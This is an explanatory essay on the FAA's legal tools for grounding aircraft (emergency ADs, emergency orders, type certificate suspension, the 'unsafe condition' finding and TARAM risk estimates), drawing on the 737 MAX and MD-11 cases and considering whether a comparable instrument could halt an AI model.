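# FAA emergency airworthiness directives, emergency orders and type certificate suspension, and whether a comparable instrument could halt an AI model

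## How an aircraft becomes legal to fly, and three ways the FAA can stop it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the part of the US Department of Transportation that regulates civil aviation. Its head, the Administrator, decides which aircraft designs are fit to build, which individual aircraft may fly and which companies may run an airline. The FAA also has three legal instruments for stopping aircraft it has already approved, sometimes within hours and for every aircraft of a design at once. An emergency airworthiness directive (emergency AD) is a binding rule the FAA sends directly to the owners and operators of an aircraft type, and it can forbid further flight from the moment they receive it. An emergency order of prohibition forbids specified operations with immediate effect. The suspension of a type certificate temporarily withdraws the FAA's approval of the design.

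The FAA's instruments for stopping aircraft work on an industry in which nobody may fly without approvals the agency has already given. Aviation is a natural place to look for how a government might halt an AI model, but the comparison is useful only if it takes those existing approvals into account.

### The chain of approvals

The first step is approval of the design. The FAA Administrator must issue a type certificate on finding that an aircraft, engine or propeller is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the FAA's minimum standards (49 U.S.C. 44704, 2019). The designer holds the certificate, which covers every unit built to the type design, meaning the drawings, specifications and limitations that define the product. A certificate can be amended to cover later models. McDonnell Douglas, for example, brought out the DC-9-80 under an amendment to the certificate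 of the original DC-9, a 1965 design (FAA, 1981).

The same article describes the certification of Boeing's 767. Boeing applied in October 1976 and first met the FAA's certification board in September 1978. In June 1979 the board told the company which standards the aircraft had to meet. The FAA expected to spend up to 50,000 hours on the project before the 767 entered airline service in late 1982. Its standards for large aircraft filled 152 pages. One of them required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defined as a one-in-a-billion chance in any hour of flight.

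About 50 FAA engineers worked on the 767, compared with some 4,000 people at Boeing. The FAA therefore deputised Boeing employees, known as designated engineering representatives, to check the routine parts of the design. *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a 1980 National Research Council report on this system, reported more technical competence in the aircraft industry than in the FAA and credited the quality of designs largely to the companies and their deputised engineers. So even in aviation, the regulator certifies machines that it understands less well than their designers do. Certification gives the regulator a written definition of the product and a body of test evidence, which it can consult when something breaks.

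Once the FAA has approved a design by issuing a type certificate, the manufacturer needs a production approval, normally a production certificate. The FAA issues this if it finds that each duplicate will conform to the type certificate. The registered owner of each finished aircraft then applies for an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA grants if the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and an inspection shows that it is in condition for safe operation. Finally, the airline needs an air carrier operating certificate (*Issuance of certificates*, 49 U.S.C. 44702), which covers the company rather than a design, a production line or a single aircraft.

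Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the FAA Administrator may amend, suspend or revoke any part of any of these certificates after deciding that safety in air commerce or air transportation and the public interest require it. The effect depends on the certificate. An airline that loses its operating certificate has to stop flying, but when one aircraft loses its airworthiness certificate, the rest of the fleet can keep flying. Suspending a production certificate halts production of new aircraft but leaves existing ones in service. Suspending a type certificate affects both new and existing aircraft of that design, as in 1979, when the FAA grounded the country's 138 DC-10s.

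Suspension is the only one of the three emergency instruments that removes a certificate. An AD and an emergency order of prohibition both leave the certificates in force, but the AD adds a requirement that each aircraft must meet, and the order forbids flying. Both still depend on the chain of certificates. The type certificate defines which aircraft count as the same product, so a fault in one is a reason to check the others. The FAA registers every airworthiness certificate, and it knows the airlines because it licenses them. Airlines must also report mechanical or structural problems, and the FAA monitors these reports for faults that the certification tests missed.

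### The Federal Aviation Act of 1958

Congress built this system in stages. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) provided for the government to rate aircraft for airworthiness. It also let the Secretary of Commerce demand full details of a new aircraft's design, including the calculations, materials and construction methods, before registering it. The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) had a separate title for safety regulation. The FAA's present powers go back to the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called. Study groups had already been working on air safety for some time, but according to *Air Law*, an article on the Act in the *Michigan Law Review*, it took several major accidents to move Congress, including two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958. The President signed the Act on 23 August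 1958.

Four of its sections matter most here. Section 603 set out the certificates, section 609 the power to suspend or revoke them, section 1005 the emergency power, and section 1006 the right to judicial review. In 1994 Congress restated all four in title 49 of the U.S. Code, where they are now sections 44704, 44709, 46105 and 46110. The old section 609 had listed the certificates that the agency could withdraw, starting with the type certificate. Congress replaced the list with "certificate issued under this chapter" to save words, according to the revision notes in the U.S. Code. The power over type certificates is therefore as old as the agency, though a reader of today's text could miss it.

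### Rules and orders

The three instruments do not all have the same legal form, and the form determines what the FAA must do before it acts. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, publishes a guide to the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs agency procedure. Under the Act, as the guide explains it, an agency makes a *rule* when it regulates future conduct in general terms, much as a legislature would. The agency must ordinarily publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let interested persons respond, a process called notice and comment. It must then publish the final text, in most instances at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

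An agency issues an *order* when it decides a matter between itself and particular parties. ACUS calls this process adjudication and includes licensing decisions in it. Some statutes require a trial-type hearing before an agency issues an order. If no statute requires one, the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes virtually no procedure. Most of what the federal government does falls into this informal category.

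In practice, the distinction between rules and orders is less clear. The U.S. Code (2016) defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", so a rule may concern a single company. It defines an order as the final disposition of any matter other than rule making. ACUS finds the words "or particular" somewhat confusing and suggests that Congress added them to cover things like rate setting.

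An emergency AD is a rule. The FAA adopts it as an amendment to part 39 of its regulations, and it binds everyone once published. The suspension of a type certificate is an order, because it decides the status of one holder's certificate. The emergency order of prohibition is harder to classify. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), it called the document an order. Like a rule, however, the document addressed a whole class of operators, applied only to future conduct and was printed in the "Rules and Regulations" section of the Federal Register. The label makes little practical difference here, because the emergency statute, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), covers both regulations and orders. Under its wording in the U.S. Code's *Investigations and Proceedings* (1997), the Administrator may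 issue either one immediately, with or without notice and without regard to the procedural part of the Administrative Procedure Act.

An emergency AD rests on the FAA's general powers, not on that emergency statute. In November 2025 an engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, tore away from an aircraft during takeoff, and the FAA grounded all MD-11s with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025). It issued the directive under 49 U.S.C. 106(g), 40113 and 44701, which cover the Administrator's general powers and the general duty to make safety rules. The FAA could skip notice and comment because the Administrative Procedure Act allows any agency to do so for good cause. The published version of the directive's successor, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), cites the same three sections.

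The FAA can issue an AD quickly under law that applies across the federal government, so another agency with power to make safety rules for its own field could act quickly in the same way. The FAA's power to act quickly by emergency order comes from a provision that Congress wrote for air commerce, and another agency has such a power only if Congress has given it one.

### The three instruments side by side

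| | Emergency AD | Emergency order of prohibition | Suspension of a type certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Rule | Order | Order, in a licensing matter |
| Statute (49 U.S.C.) | 106(g), 40113, 44701 | 40113(a), 46105(c) | 44709 |
| Finding required | An unsafe condition in a product, likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design | An emergency related to safety in air commerce that requires immediate action | Safety in air commerce or air transportation and the public interest require it |
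| Addressee | Known owners and operators; after publication, everyone | The operators it describes | The certificate holder |
| Takes effect | On receipt; for everyone else, on a published date | Immediately | After the holder has had a chance to answer, with a stay if the holder appeals; at once if the FAA declares an emergency |
| Who reviews it | The FAA, on comments received afterwards; the courts | A federal court of appeals | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), then a federal court of appeals |

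The NTSB is independent of the FAA, and under U.S. Code section 44709 it is not bound by the Administrator's findings of fact when it hears an appeal. A court of appeals, however, must accept the agency's findings if substantial evidence supports them. The holder of a suspended type certificate, who appeals to the NTSB, therefore gets a fuller review of the facts than an airline that challenges an emergency order in court.

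The FAA can also use these instruments in sequence. The 737 MAX order kept the aircraft grounded while the FAA and Boeing worked out what to fix. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, and *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explained that an ordinary AD would replace it for the existing US fleet. The AD made the fix part of the regulations and required corrective action before further flight.

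A state that never approved an AI model has no certificate to suspend, so it would have to set up some form of licensing before it could use the instrument in the third column of the table. An AD requires less groundwork. It needs an agency with power to make safety rules, and a product defined closely enough that the agency can find a fault in one unit and infer it in the rest. An emergency order requires the least. In March 2019 the Acting Administrator grounded the 737 MAX on evidence of "some similarities" between two crashes, while the investigations were still under way and he did not know what had caused them.

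Even so, his order depended on earlier FAA work. It named two models, the 737-8 and the 737-9, and certification had already defined which aircraft those names covered. It bound airlines that held FAA certificates and could lose them if they flew those aircraft. But a developer can retrain an AI model without changing its name, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can copy them exactly and run them elsewhere. To use the quickest of the three instruments on AI, an agency would still have to specify which model it meant and know who was running it.

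## What the FAA must find: the "unsafe condition"

Before issuing an AD, emergency or ordinary, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in the product. It must also find that the same condition is "likely to exist or develop" in other products built to that type design (section 39.5, eCFR, *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, 2002).

Part 39 does not define "unsafe condition". It sets no minimum for how severe or probable a hazard must be, or for how sure the FAA must be that it exists, and it does not limit where the hazard comes from. According to the FAA's page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the process of issuing a directive begins when an FAA safety engineer fills in a worksheet. The finding therefore depends heavily on engineering judgement and on a method of estimating risk that the FAA developed outside the regulation.

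### From one aircraft to the fleet

The first part of the test concerns an aircraft the FAA has evidence about, often because it has crashed. The second part is a prediction about aircraft of the same type design on which nothing has gone wrong yet. A weakness in the design will be in all of them, so the FAA need not examine the rest of the fleet before it acts. The words "or develop" also bring in aircraft that are sound today. If a part tends to crack after 20,000 flights, the FAA can order owners to inspect or replace it while it is still intact.

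Under part 39, a directive applies to every product it identifies, even one that the owner has altered in the area concerned. If the alteration interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. The owner must also propose specific actions to address the unsafe condition, unless he can show that the alteration has already removed it.

### Design faults, bad parts and bad maintenance

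A product can meet every certification standard and still have an unsafe condition. The 737 MAX is the clearest example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA declared an unsafe condition in the 737 MAX nine days later. In early 2019, FAA engineers reviewed the certification of MCAS, and their draft report recorded no noncompliance by Boeing. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

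The committee's staff concluded that if MCAS complied with the rules and still made the aircraft unsafe, the certification process had fundamental problems. That may be right, but it is also a good reason to keep the test for an unsafe condition separate from the test for compliance. Certification standards cover the hazards that regulators anticipated. An accident can reveal one they missed, and the FAA could not act on it if it first had to show that the manufacturer had broken a rule.

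A fault can also be a departure from the approved design. A plating process had made some slat tracks on Boeing 737s brittle. These tracks guide the movable panels on the front edge of the wing. According to the House committee, the FAA addressed the hazard in June 2019 with an AD ordering inspections, and over the following winter it separately proposed $9.3 million in penalties against Boeing for allegedly installing the weakened tracks on 311 aircraft.

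Poor maintenance by one operator usually fails the second part of the test. If a mechanic leaves out a bolt, the aircraft is unsafe, but his mistake is no reason to expect missing bolts on other aircraft. The FAA can then act against the mechanic or the airline. A maintenance error can meet the second part if the design makes the mistake easy, or if several airlines follow the same harmful procedure. Both maintenance and design contributed to the DC-10 pylon cracks of 1979, because maintenance crews caused the damage but the design was vulnerable to it.

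Pilot error is treated similarly. A crew's mistake is not a condition in the product, but a malfunction that leaves the crew only a few seconds to save the aircraft is. The FAA was not consistent about this after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 it issued a directive, which required it to find that the same condition was likely in other aircraft. But in February 2019 its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two members of Congress and, by the committee's account, described the accident as a "one-off".

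### When nobody knows the cause

The FAA does not have to know why something failed. It grounded the MD-11 in November 2025 while the cause of an engine detachment was still under investigation. Six days later, with the cause still under investigation, it extended the directive to the MD-10 and DC-10 because their engine pylons were similar in design. Together, the two groups included 167 US-registered aircraft.

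Investigators had not yet determined whether the pylon failed because of a design weakness, a bad part or poor maintenance, so the FAA could not have sorted the case into any of the categories above. It described the unsafe condition by its effect, the loss of an engine and pylon and possibly of the aircraft, and inferred the risk to other aircraft from the structure they shared. Whether such an inference justifies action depends on how severe the hazard is. If a reading light were faulty, not knowing the cause would be a reason to wait. But a detached engine can destroy an aircraft, and the FAA gave the severity of the hazard as its reason for prohibiting flight until each aircraft had passed an inspection.

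### When the hazard depends on the crew

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew much more about the mechanism, but the outcome depended on what the pilots did. Its emergency AD of 7 November 2018 described the condition as a single faulty sensor reading that could produce repeated nose-down commands and possibly drive the aircraft into the ground. The directive gave US operators three days to revise their flight manuals, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. It did not require any change to the software or the sensor.

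The revised manual listed warning signs, such as disagreeing airspeed readings and a shaking control column. If the nose-down movement came with any of them, the crew was to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The stabiliser is the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, and following the procedure meant switching off the motor that moves it. The directive did not name MCAS, which most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of. FAA engineers had mentioned it in their draft, but the agency removed the reference. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson later told the committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more.

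Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people work with machines, told the same committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. In her view, the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots using the list would take longer to work out what was wrong. She also objected that the directive required no training.

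Her criticism applies to the remedy. The finding was sound, because the product was hazardous even if a well-prepared crew could overcome the hazard. Once the FAA has found an unsafe condition, it has a very wide choice of remedies, because Part 39 allows a directive to require inspections, operating limits or any other action needed to resolve the condition. The FAA made the same kind of legal finding when it changed some pages in a manual in 2018 and when it grounded a fleet in 2025.

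### How the FAA puts a number on risk

For large passenger and cargo aircraft, the FAA estimates the danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which dates from 2011. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the FAA uses the results in deciding whether an unsafe condition exists and what to do about it. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association of aircraft parts makers, reported that the FAA had released a draft revision of the method.

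The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives a formula for faults that occur at a steady rate. The formula multiplies seven inputs to get the number of deaths to expect if the FAA requires no correction. The right-hand column below applies it to an invented fleet.

| Input | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the fault occurs per flight hour | 1 in a million |
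| Utilisation | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 8 |
| Time | Days over which the fault remains | 10,000 |
| Number of aircraft | Size of the affected fleet | 500 |
| Conditional probability | Chance that the fault leads to a given accident | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal injury ratio | Share of those exposed who die in such an accident | 1 |
| Exposed occupants | People on board | 150 |

The first four inputs give the number of times the fault will occur, which is 40 here. Multiplying that by the conditional probability gives 0.4 accidents, and multiplying again by the last two inputs gives 60 deaths. Engineers take the fatal injury ratio from past accidents where they can. It is often well below 1, because many accidents, such as running off the end of a runway, kill nobody. For faults that become more likely with age, such as fatigue cracks, a second version of the formula replaces the steady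 rate with a forecast of how many aircraft will develop the fault.

For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the FAA leaves out the last input and counts "weighted events". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one event and a crash that kills half counts as half an event, so a small aircraft does not look safe just because it has few seats. The FAA also calculates individual risk, the chance that a person on board will die in an hour of flight. In the example, it is one in 100 million. FAA managers compare the fleet and individual figures with guideline levels when they decide whether there is a safety issue.

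To find how long managers have to fix the fault, the engineer separately calculates how many days it will take for the expected toll to reach three deaths, or 0.02 weighted events for smaller aircraft. The two limits coincide at 150 people on board, because 150 times 0.02 is three. The invented fleet would reach them after 500 days. An engineer who reported 60 deaths would therefore be telling managers that the fault needs fixing and that they have about 16 months to do it. The fleet could keep flying in the meantime, provided the individual risk was also acceptable.

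None of these levels binds the FAA, since the handbook has no force of law. The results also depend on the quality of the inputs. Under the draft, engineers who lack data should use their best estimate without padding it for caution, because padding could overstate the danger. When uncertainty is high, the draft recommends repeating the calculation with a high and a low value. It singles out conditional probability as an input to test this way, particularly when that probability depends on human reliability.

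### The December 2018 assessment

The FAA completed a TARAM assessment of the 737 MAX on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. It assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years, and that only one crew in 100 would fail to react correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. According to the committee, the assessment projected more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

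Published accounts differ slightly on the figures. FlightGlobal quoted the committee as saying "as many as 15" crashes when it first released the analysis in December 2019. *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by ProgramBusiness, put the fleet's life at 30 to 45 years. In its final report, the committee added that the estimate already allowed for the November directive, so the FAA expected about 15 crashes even with the new pages in the manual.

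The 737 MAX kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, on 10 March 2019. When asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft in December, Dickson said the agency had believed the emergency AD was sufficient, according to the magazine Aerospace America. He also told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident. But in later written answers, he said the FAA had already decided when it issued the directive that the permanent fix would be a design change to address MCAS. It expected Boeing to have one ready by July 2019.

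The forecast of 15 crashes is a weaker case for a halt than it looks, because it covered 30 years and a fleet many times larger than the one then flying, and the FAA expected to remove the fault within months. The committee's figures allow a rough calculation of the risk in between. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) gives the worldwide fleet as 387 aircraft in March 2019. A fleet of that size would accumulate about 225 aircraft-years between December and July. The chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 1 in 40, and the expected toll was between four and five deaths.

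Those four or five deaths are slightly above the level of three in the 2025 draft. The FAA had identified a fault that it had to fix, and it accepted what was, on its own assumptions, a small chance of disaster while it waited.

The assumption about the crews was the weak point. The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in one changes the result by the same factor. If ten crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 1 in 4. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to react correctly within 10 seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the same failure in a simulator, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

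An FAA spokesman said in the *Journal* story that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. But a 99 per cent success rate does not seem conservative for crews facing several alarms at once, many of whom did not know how the system worked. One simulator session does not establish the true rate either, but it was reason enough to repeat the calculation with a lower one.

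A forecast of 15 crashes had not persuaded the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. It grounded the fleet in March 2019, after a second crash, relying on similarities between the two. Bahrami told the committee that Boeing showed him the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other, along with evidence from the wreckage that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. He said he then went to the Acting Administrator's office and told him they had to ground the fleet.

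### An elastic standard

The obvious criticism of the "unsafe condition" is that it is flexible enough to justify whatever the FAA has decided to do. Neither part 39 nor TARAM ties a given level of danger to a given response, so manufacturers and passengers cannot tell in advance what will ground an aircraft. In 2022 the National Academies found that neither the TARAM handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. That was the central question with the 737 MAX, because the risk estimate depended heavily on a guess about pilots.

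The standard is loose, but that lets the FAA act before it knows the cause of an accident. After a first accident, the FAA may have only one event to go on and no way to estimate how likely another is. If the regulation had required a calculated risk above a fixed level, the FAA might have had to let the MD-11 fly until investigators could supply the data for the calculation. Nor would the FAA necessarily have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018 under such a rule, because the calculation would have used the same low estimate of crew failures.

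This is a good answer to the complaint that the FAA can ground aircraft too easily, but not to the opposite complaint, that it can find a lethal fault and choose a mild remedy. An agency that used the same test for AI models would be just as free to act early or hold back. Congress could limit its freedom to hold back without making it slower to act, for example by requiring it to publish its risk estimate and reasons whenever it leaves a dangerous product in use. Part 39 contains no such requirement. The December 2018 assessment became public at a congressional hearing a year after the FAA completed it, and the committee never established which of the agency's leaders had known about it.

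## Emergency airworthiness directives and the good-cause exception

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition, but it must normally go through notice and comment and then wait 30 days before the directive takes effect. This process can take many months. The FAA can move faster if it has good cause, and it has used this exception to ground aircraft the day after an accident.

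### Three speeds

The FAA ordinarily takes public comment on an airworthiness directive before deciding whether to issue it. In November 2026 it proposed a directive on some Dassault Falcon business jets because a manufacturing fault may have damaged the links in their main landing gear. According to AVweb's *Falcon Owners Could Face $300K Landing Gear Directive*, up to 178 US aircraft have the suspect parts, and replacing the landing gear could cost as much as $303,060 per aircraft. The European regulator had issued its own directive in January. Neither agency had identified any accident or landing gear failure caused by the fault, so the FAA could give owners until 28 December to comment on a directive that could cost them up to $53.9 million in total.

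Comments can also improve a directive. Boeing lacked records of required sealant inspections in the centre fuel tanks of certain 787s, 60 of them on the US register. The FAA proposed inspections, and both Boeing and American Airlines asked for changes. According to AVweb's *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, the agency accepted Boeing's proposal to allow certain repairs and clarified where operators had to test the sealant. It set 7 December 2026 as the effective date. The hazard was a fuel tank explosion during a lightning strike, which is at least as bad as losing an engine. The FAA will therefore take comments even on a potentially catastrophic fault if it thinks there is time.

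If there is less time, the FAA can issue a binding directive as a final rule without proposing it first, and invite comments afterwards. It did this with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) after a report that a helicopter had lost its horizontal stabiliser in flight. The directive requires operators of six models to inspect the stabiliser and its attachments.

An emergency AD is faster still, because it binds known owners and operators before the Federal Register prints it.

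| | Proposed rule | Immediately adopted rule | Emergency AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the FAA does first | Publishes a proposal | Publishes the final rule | Sends the directive to known owners and operators |
| When it takes comments | Before it adopts the rule | After it publishes the rule | After it publishes the rule |
| When the directive binds | Normally at least 30 days after the FAA publishes the final rule | On the date in the published rule, which can be less than 30 days away | On receipt; for everyone else, on the date in the published rule |
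| Good cause | Not needed | Needed to skip prior comment, and again to shorten the 30 days | Needed to skip prior comment, and again to shorten the 30 days |

Problems with the same part of the same aircraft can require the FAA to act at different speeds. When an operator found a crack in a bracket at the rear of the engine pylon, the FAA proposed inspections of the DC-10 and MD-10 through ordinary notice and comment. In November 2025, after the MD-11 accident, it grounded those models by emergency AD.

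### Two findings of good cause

The Administrative Procedure Act contains two good-cause exceptions, and the FAA needs both to issue an emergency AD. Under 5 U.S.C. 553(b), an agency may skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include the finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained the three terms in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). Comment is impracticable if waiting for it would keep the agency from doing its job in time, as when a safety investigation shows that a new rule is needed immediately. It is unnecessary for routine changes that hardly affect anyone. It is contrary to the public interest if announcing a rule in advance would itself do harm, for example by giving people time to exploit a loophole before the agency closes it.

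When it grounded aircraft in 2025, the FAA claimed that public comment was both impracticable and contrary to the public interest. Only impracticability fits the court's definitions well. The danger was that MD-11s would keep flying during the comment period, not that announcing a proposal to ground them would make an engine more likely to detach. The FAA needs only one of the three grounds, so the weakness of its other claim matters little.

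The exception in 553(d) lets an agency shorten the 30-day wait, which gives people time to comply. An agency may need one exception without the other. If it took comments for six months and then, because an accident had just happened, brought the final rule into force the next day, it would need good cause under 553(d) only. An agency that corrected a misprint without asking for comments, and then waited 30 days, would need good cause under 553(b) only.

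### How a directive binds before publication

The good-cause exception removes the delays, but people still need notice of a rule before they can follow it. Publication in the Federal Register usually counts as notice to everyone, whether or not they read it. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an agency cannot enforce a rule that should have been published there but was not against a person unless that person has "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

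The FAA uses this exception when it sends an emergency AD directly. The directive binds each airline when the airline receives it, so two airlines may have to stop flying at slightly different times. An owner who never receives the directive need not comply until the published effective date. This gap is usually harmless in aviation because the FAA knows who operates the large aircraft. An agency regulating AI could notify a developer just as quickly, but it could bind most people running downloaded copies of a model only by publishing the order.

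### The MD-11 and DC-10 groundings

On 4 November 2025 the left engine and pylon of a UPS MD-11F cargo aircraft separated from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed into buildings beyond the airport, killing 15 people, including all three pilots, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off plane jet* (2026). Some earlier reports gave the toll as 14.

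Boeing, which took over the MD-11's manufacturer in 1997, recommended that operators ground the aircraft. On 8 November, four days after the crash, the FAA made the recommendation legally binding with emergency AD 2025-23-51. Broderick (2025) pointed out in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* that the grounding gave investigators time to work while removing the risk of a similar accident.

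An airline may decline a manufacturer's recommendation, but it may not fly in breach of an AD. This difference may explain why the FAA needed an emergency rule even though the manufacturer had already told airlines to stop flying. Years before the part broke, Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of it, but UPS never required its mechanics to carry them out, ABC News reported.

The FAA published the directive in the Federal Register on 14 November. It estimated that the grounding affected 109 US aircraft, allowed 45 days for comments and set an effective date 15 days away for anyone who had not received the directive personally. By the end of that day, the FAA had sent operators a replacement, emergency AD 2025-23-53, which added the DC-10 and MD-10 and brought the total to 167 US aircraft. The FAA published the replacement on 24 November, made it effective on 1 December for anyone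 who had not received it personally and accepted comments until 8 January 2026.

The ordinary procedure would have taken much longer. If the FAA had published a proposal on 8 November, allowed the same 45 days for comments, answered them all on the last day and then waited 30 days, the directive could not have taken effect before 22 January 2026. In practice, reading and answering the comments would have added weeks or months, and no AD would have stopped operators from flying the MD-11 in the meantime.

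In the version of the extended directive that it sent to operators, the FAA gave two reasons for skipping public comment. It said the danger was severe enough to require an immediate halt, and the time allowed for compliance was "shorter than the time necessary for the public to comment". When it published the directive ten days later, it left out the point about time and relied on "the severity of the unsafe condition". The omitted reason was the stronger one, because the FAA did take comments on the 787 sealant directive, which also concerned a possible catastrophe. The pylon problem was different because it could cause a crash on the next flight.

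The FAA justified waiving the 30-day wait in a single sentence, citing the same reasons. That is sound enough for a grounding, since waiting would have allowed another month of the flights the FAA was trying to prevent.

Skipping comment also relieved the FAA of other work. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyse how certain proposed rules will affect small businesses, but not when an agency dispenses with notice for good cause. The FAA also certified that the directive was not a "significant regulatory action", which the White House must review before an agency issues it. The FAA said it had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would cost, so it could ground 167 aircraft without giving an estimate. When it has time, it must estimate the cost of even a $2,890 inspection.

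### How the grounding ended

The FAA had prohibited flight until operators inspected each aircraft, and made any necessary repairs, using a method that one of its managers had approved. Boeing still had to work out that method, so the inspection order was in effect a complete ban, which lasted six months.

Boeing submitted its solution to the FAA in the spring, after working on it with FedEx, the only operator to have said publicly that it wanted to fly the MD-11 again. At a meeting in early May, FedEx executives told employees that the company planned to send technicians to 16 places around the world to remove the pylons from its 29 grounded aircraft. They would ship the pylons to Memphis and Indianapolis, where mechanics would fit redesigned bearings. The FAA had said nothing publicly about the inspections or what would follow, and declined to answer questions from the press, according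 to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*.

In April 2026 Rep. Morgan McGarvey, who represents Louisville, praised the FAA's grounding of the MD-11 and asked the agency to make it permanent. In a letter published by his office, he argued that the aircraft's structural record justified this and that the FAA clearly had the power to do it.

The FAA instead approved Boeing's method in May. FedEx flew two MD-11s commercially on Sunday 10 May, one to Los Angeles and one to Miami. Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that airlines had to replace a structural component on each aircraft before flying it. The FAA confirmed its approval the next day in a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. The statement addressed the MD-11 but did not mention the DC-10 or MD-10.

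The FAA did not have to withdraw the directive to let the aircraft fly, because it had made flight conditional on an approved inspection and repair, and operators could now meet that condition. News reports described this as the end of the grounding, but under the directive's terms an aircraft that had not had the work done still could not fly in late 2026. By 30 September FedEx had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service, and it planned to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). UPS had retired its MD-11s after the crash. The FAA had called the directive an interim action and left open the possibility of another rule.

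### The 787 in 2013 and the 737-9 in 2024

The FAA has used emergency ADs in the same way for newer aircraft. In January 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 in the United States after a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston and another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. United, the only US airline then flying the 787, had six. The FAA approved a redesigned battery system in April, although investigators had not yet established why the batteries failed.

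On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The FAA issued an emergency AD the next day, grounding 737-9s fitted with the panel until operators had inspected them. It estimated that the order affected about 171 aircraft worldwide and approved an inspection method on 24 January.

The good-cause exception let the FAA act within days in all three cases. The groundings lasted under three weeks for the 737-9, three months for the 787 and six months for the MD-11, depending on how long the manufacturer took to find a remedy that the FAA would accept.

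### How courts review good cause

An airline that thinks the FAA lacked good cause normally has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to set the directive aside. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit repeated its view that the exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced", but ruled for the FAA.

The case concerned two Saudi pilots who had lost their US pilot certificates. In January 2003 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had adopted rules without first asking for comments. Under these rules, the FAA would suspend or revoke the certificate of anyone the TSA judged to be a threat. The court accepted that, after the attacks of September 2001, waiting for comments could have kept the agencies from dealing with an imminent danger to aircraft and people.

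The Ninth Circuit had also sided with the agency in *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995). After a run of fatal crashes on sightseeing flights in Hawaii, the FAA imposed new safety rules on tour operators, including a minimum flying height, without first taking public comments. The operators sued, and the court held that the accidents gave the FAA good cause to skip that step.

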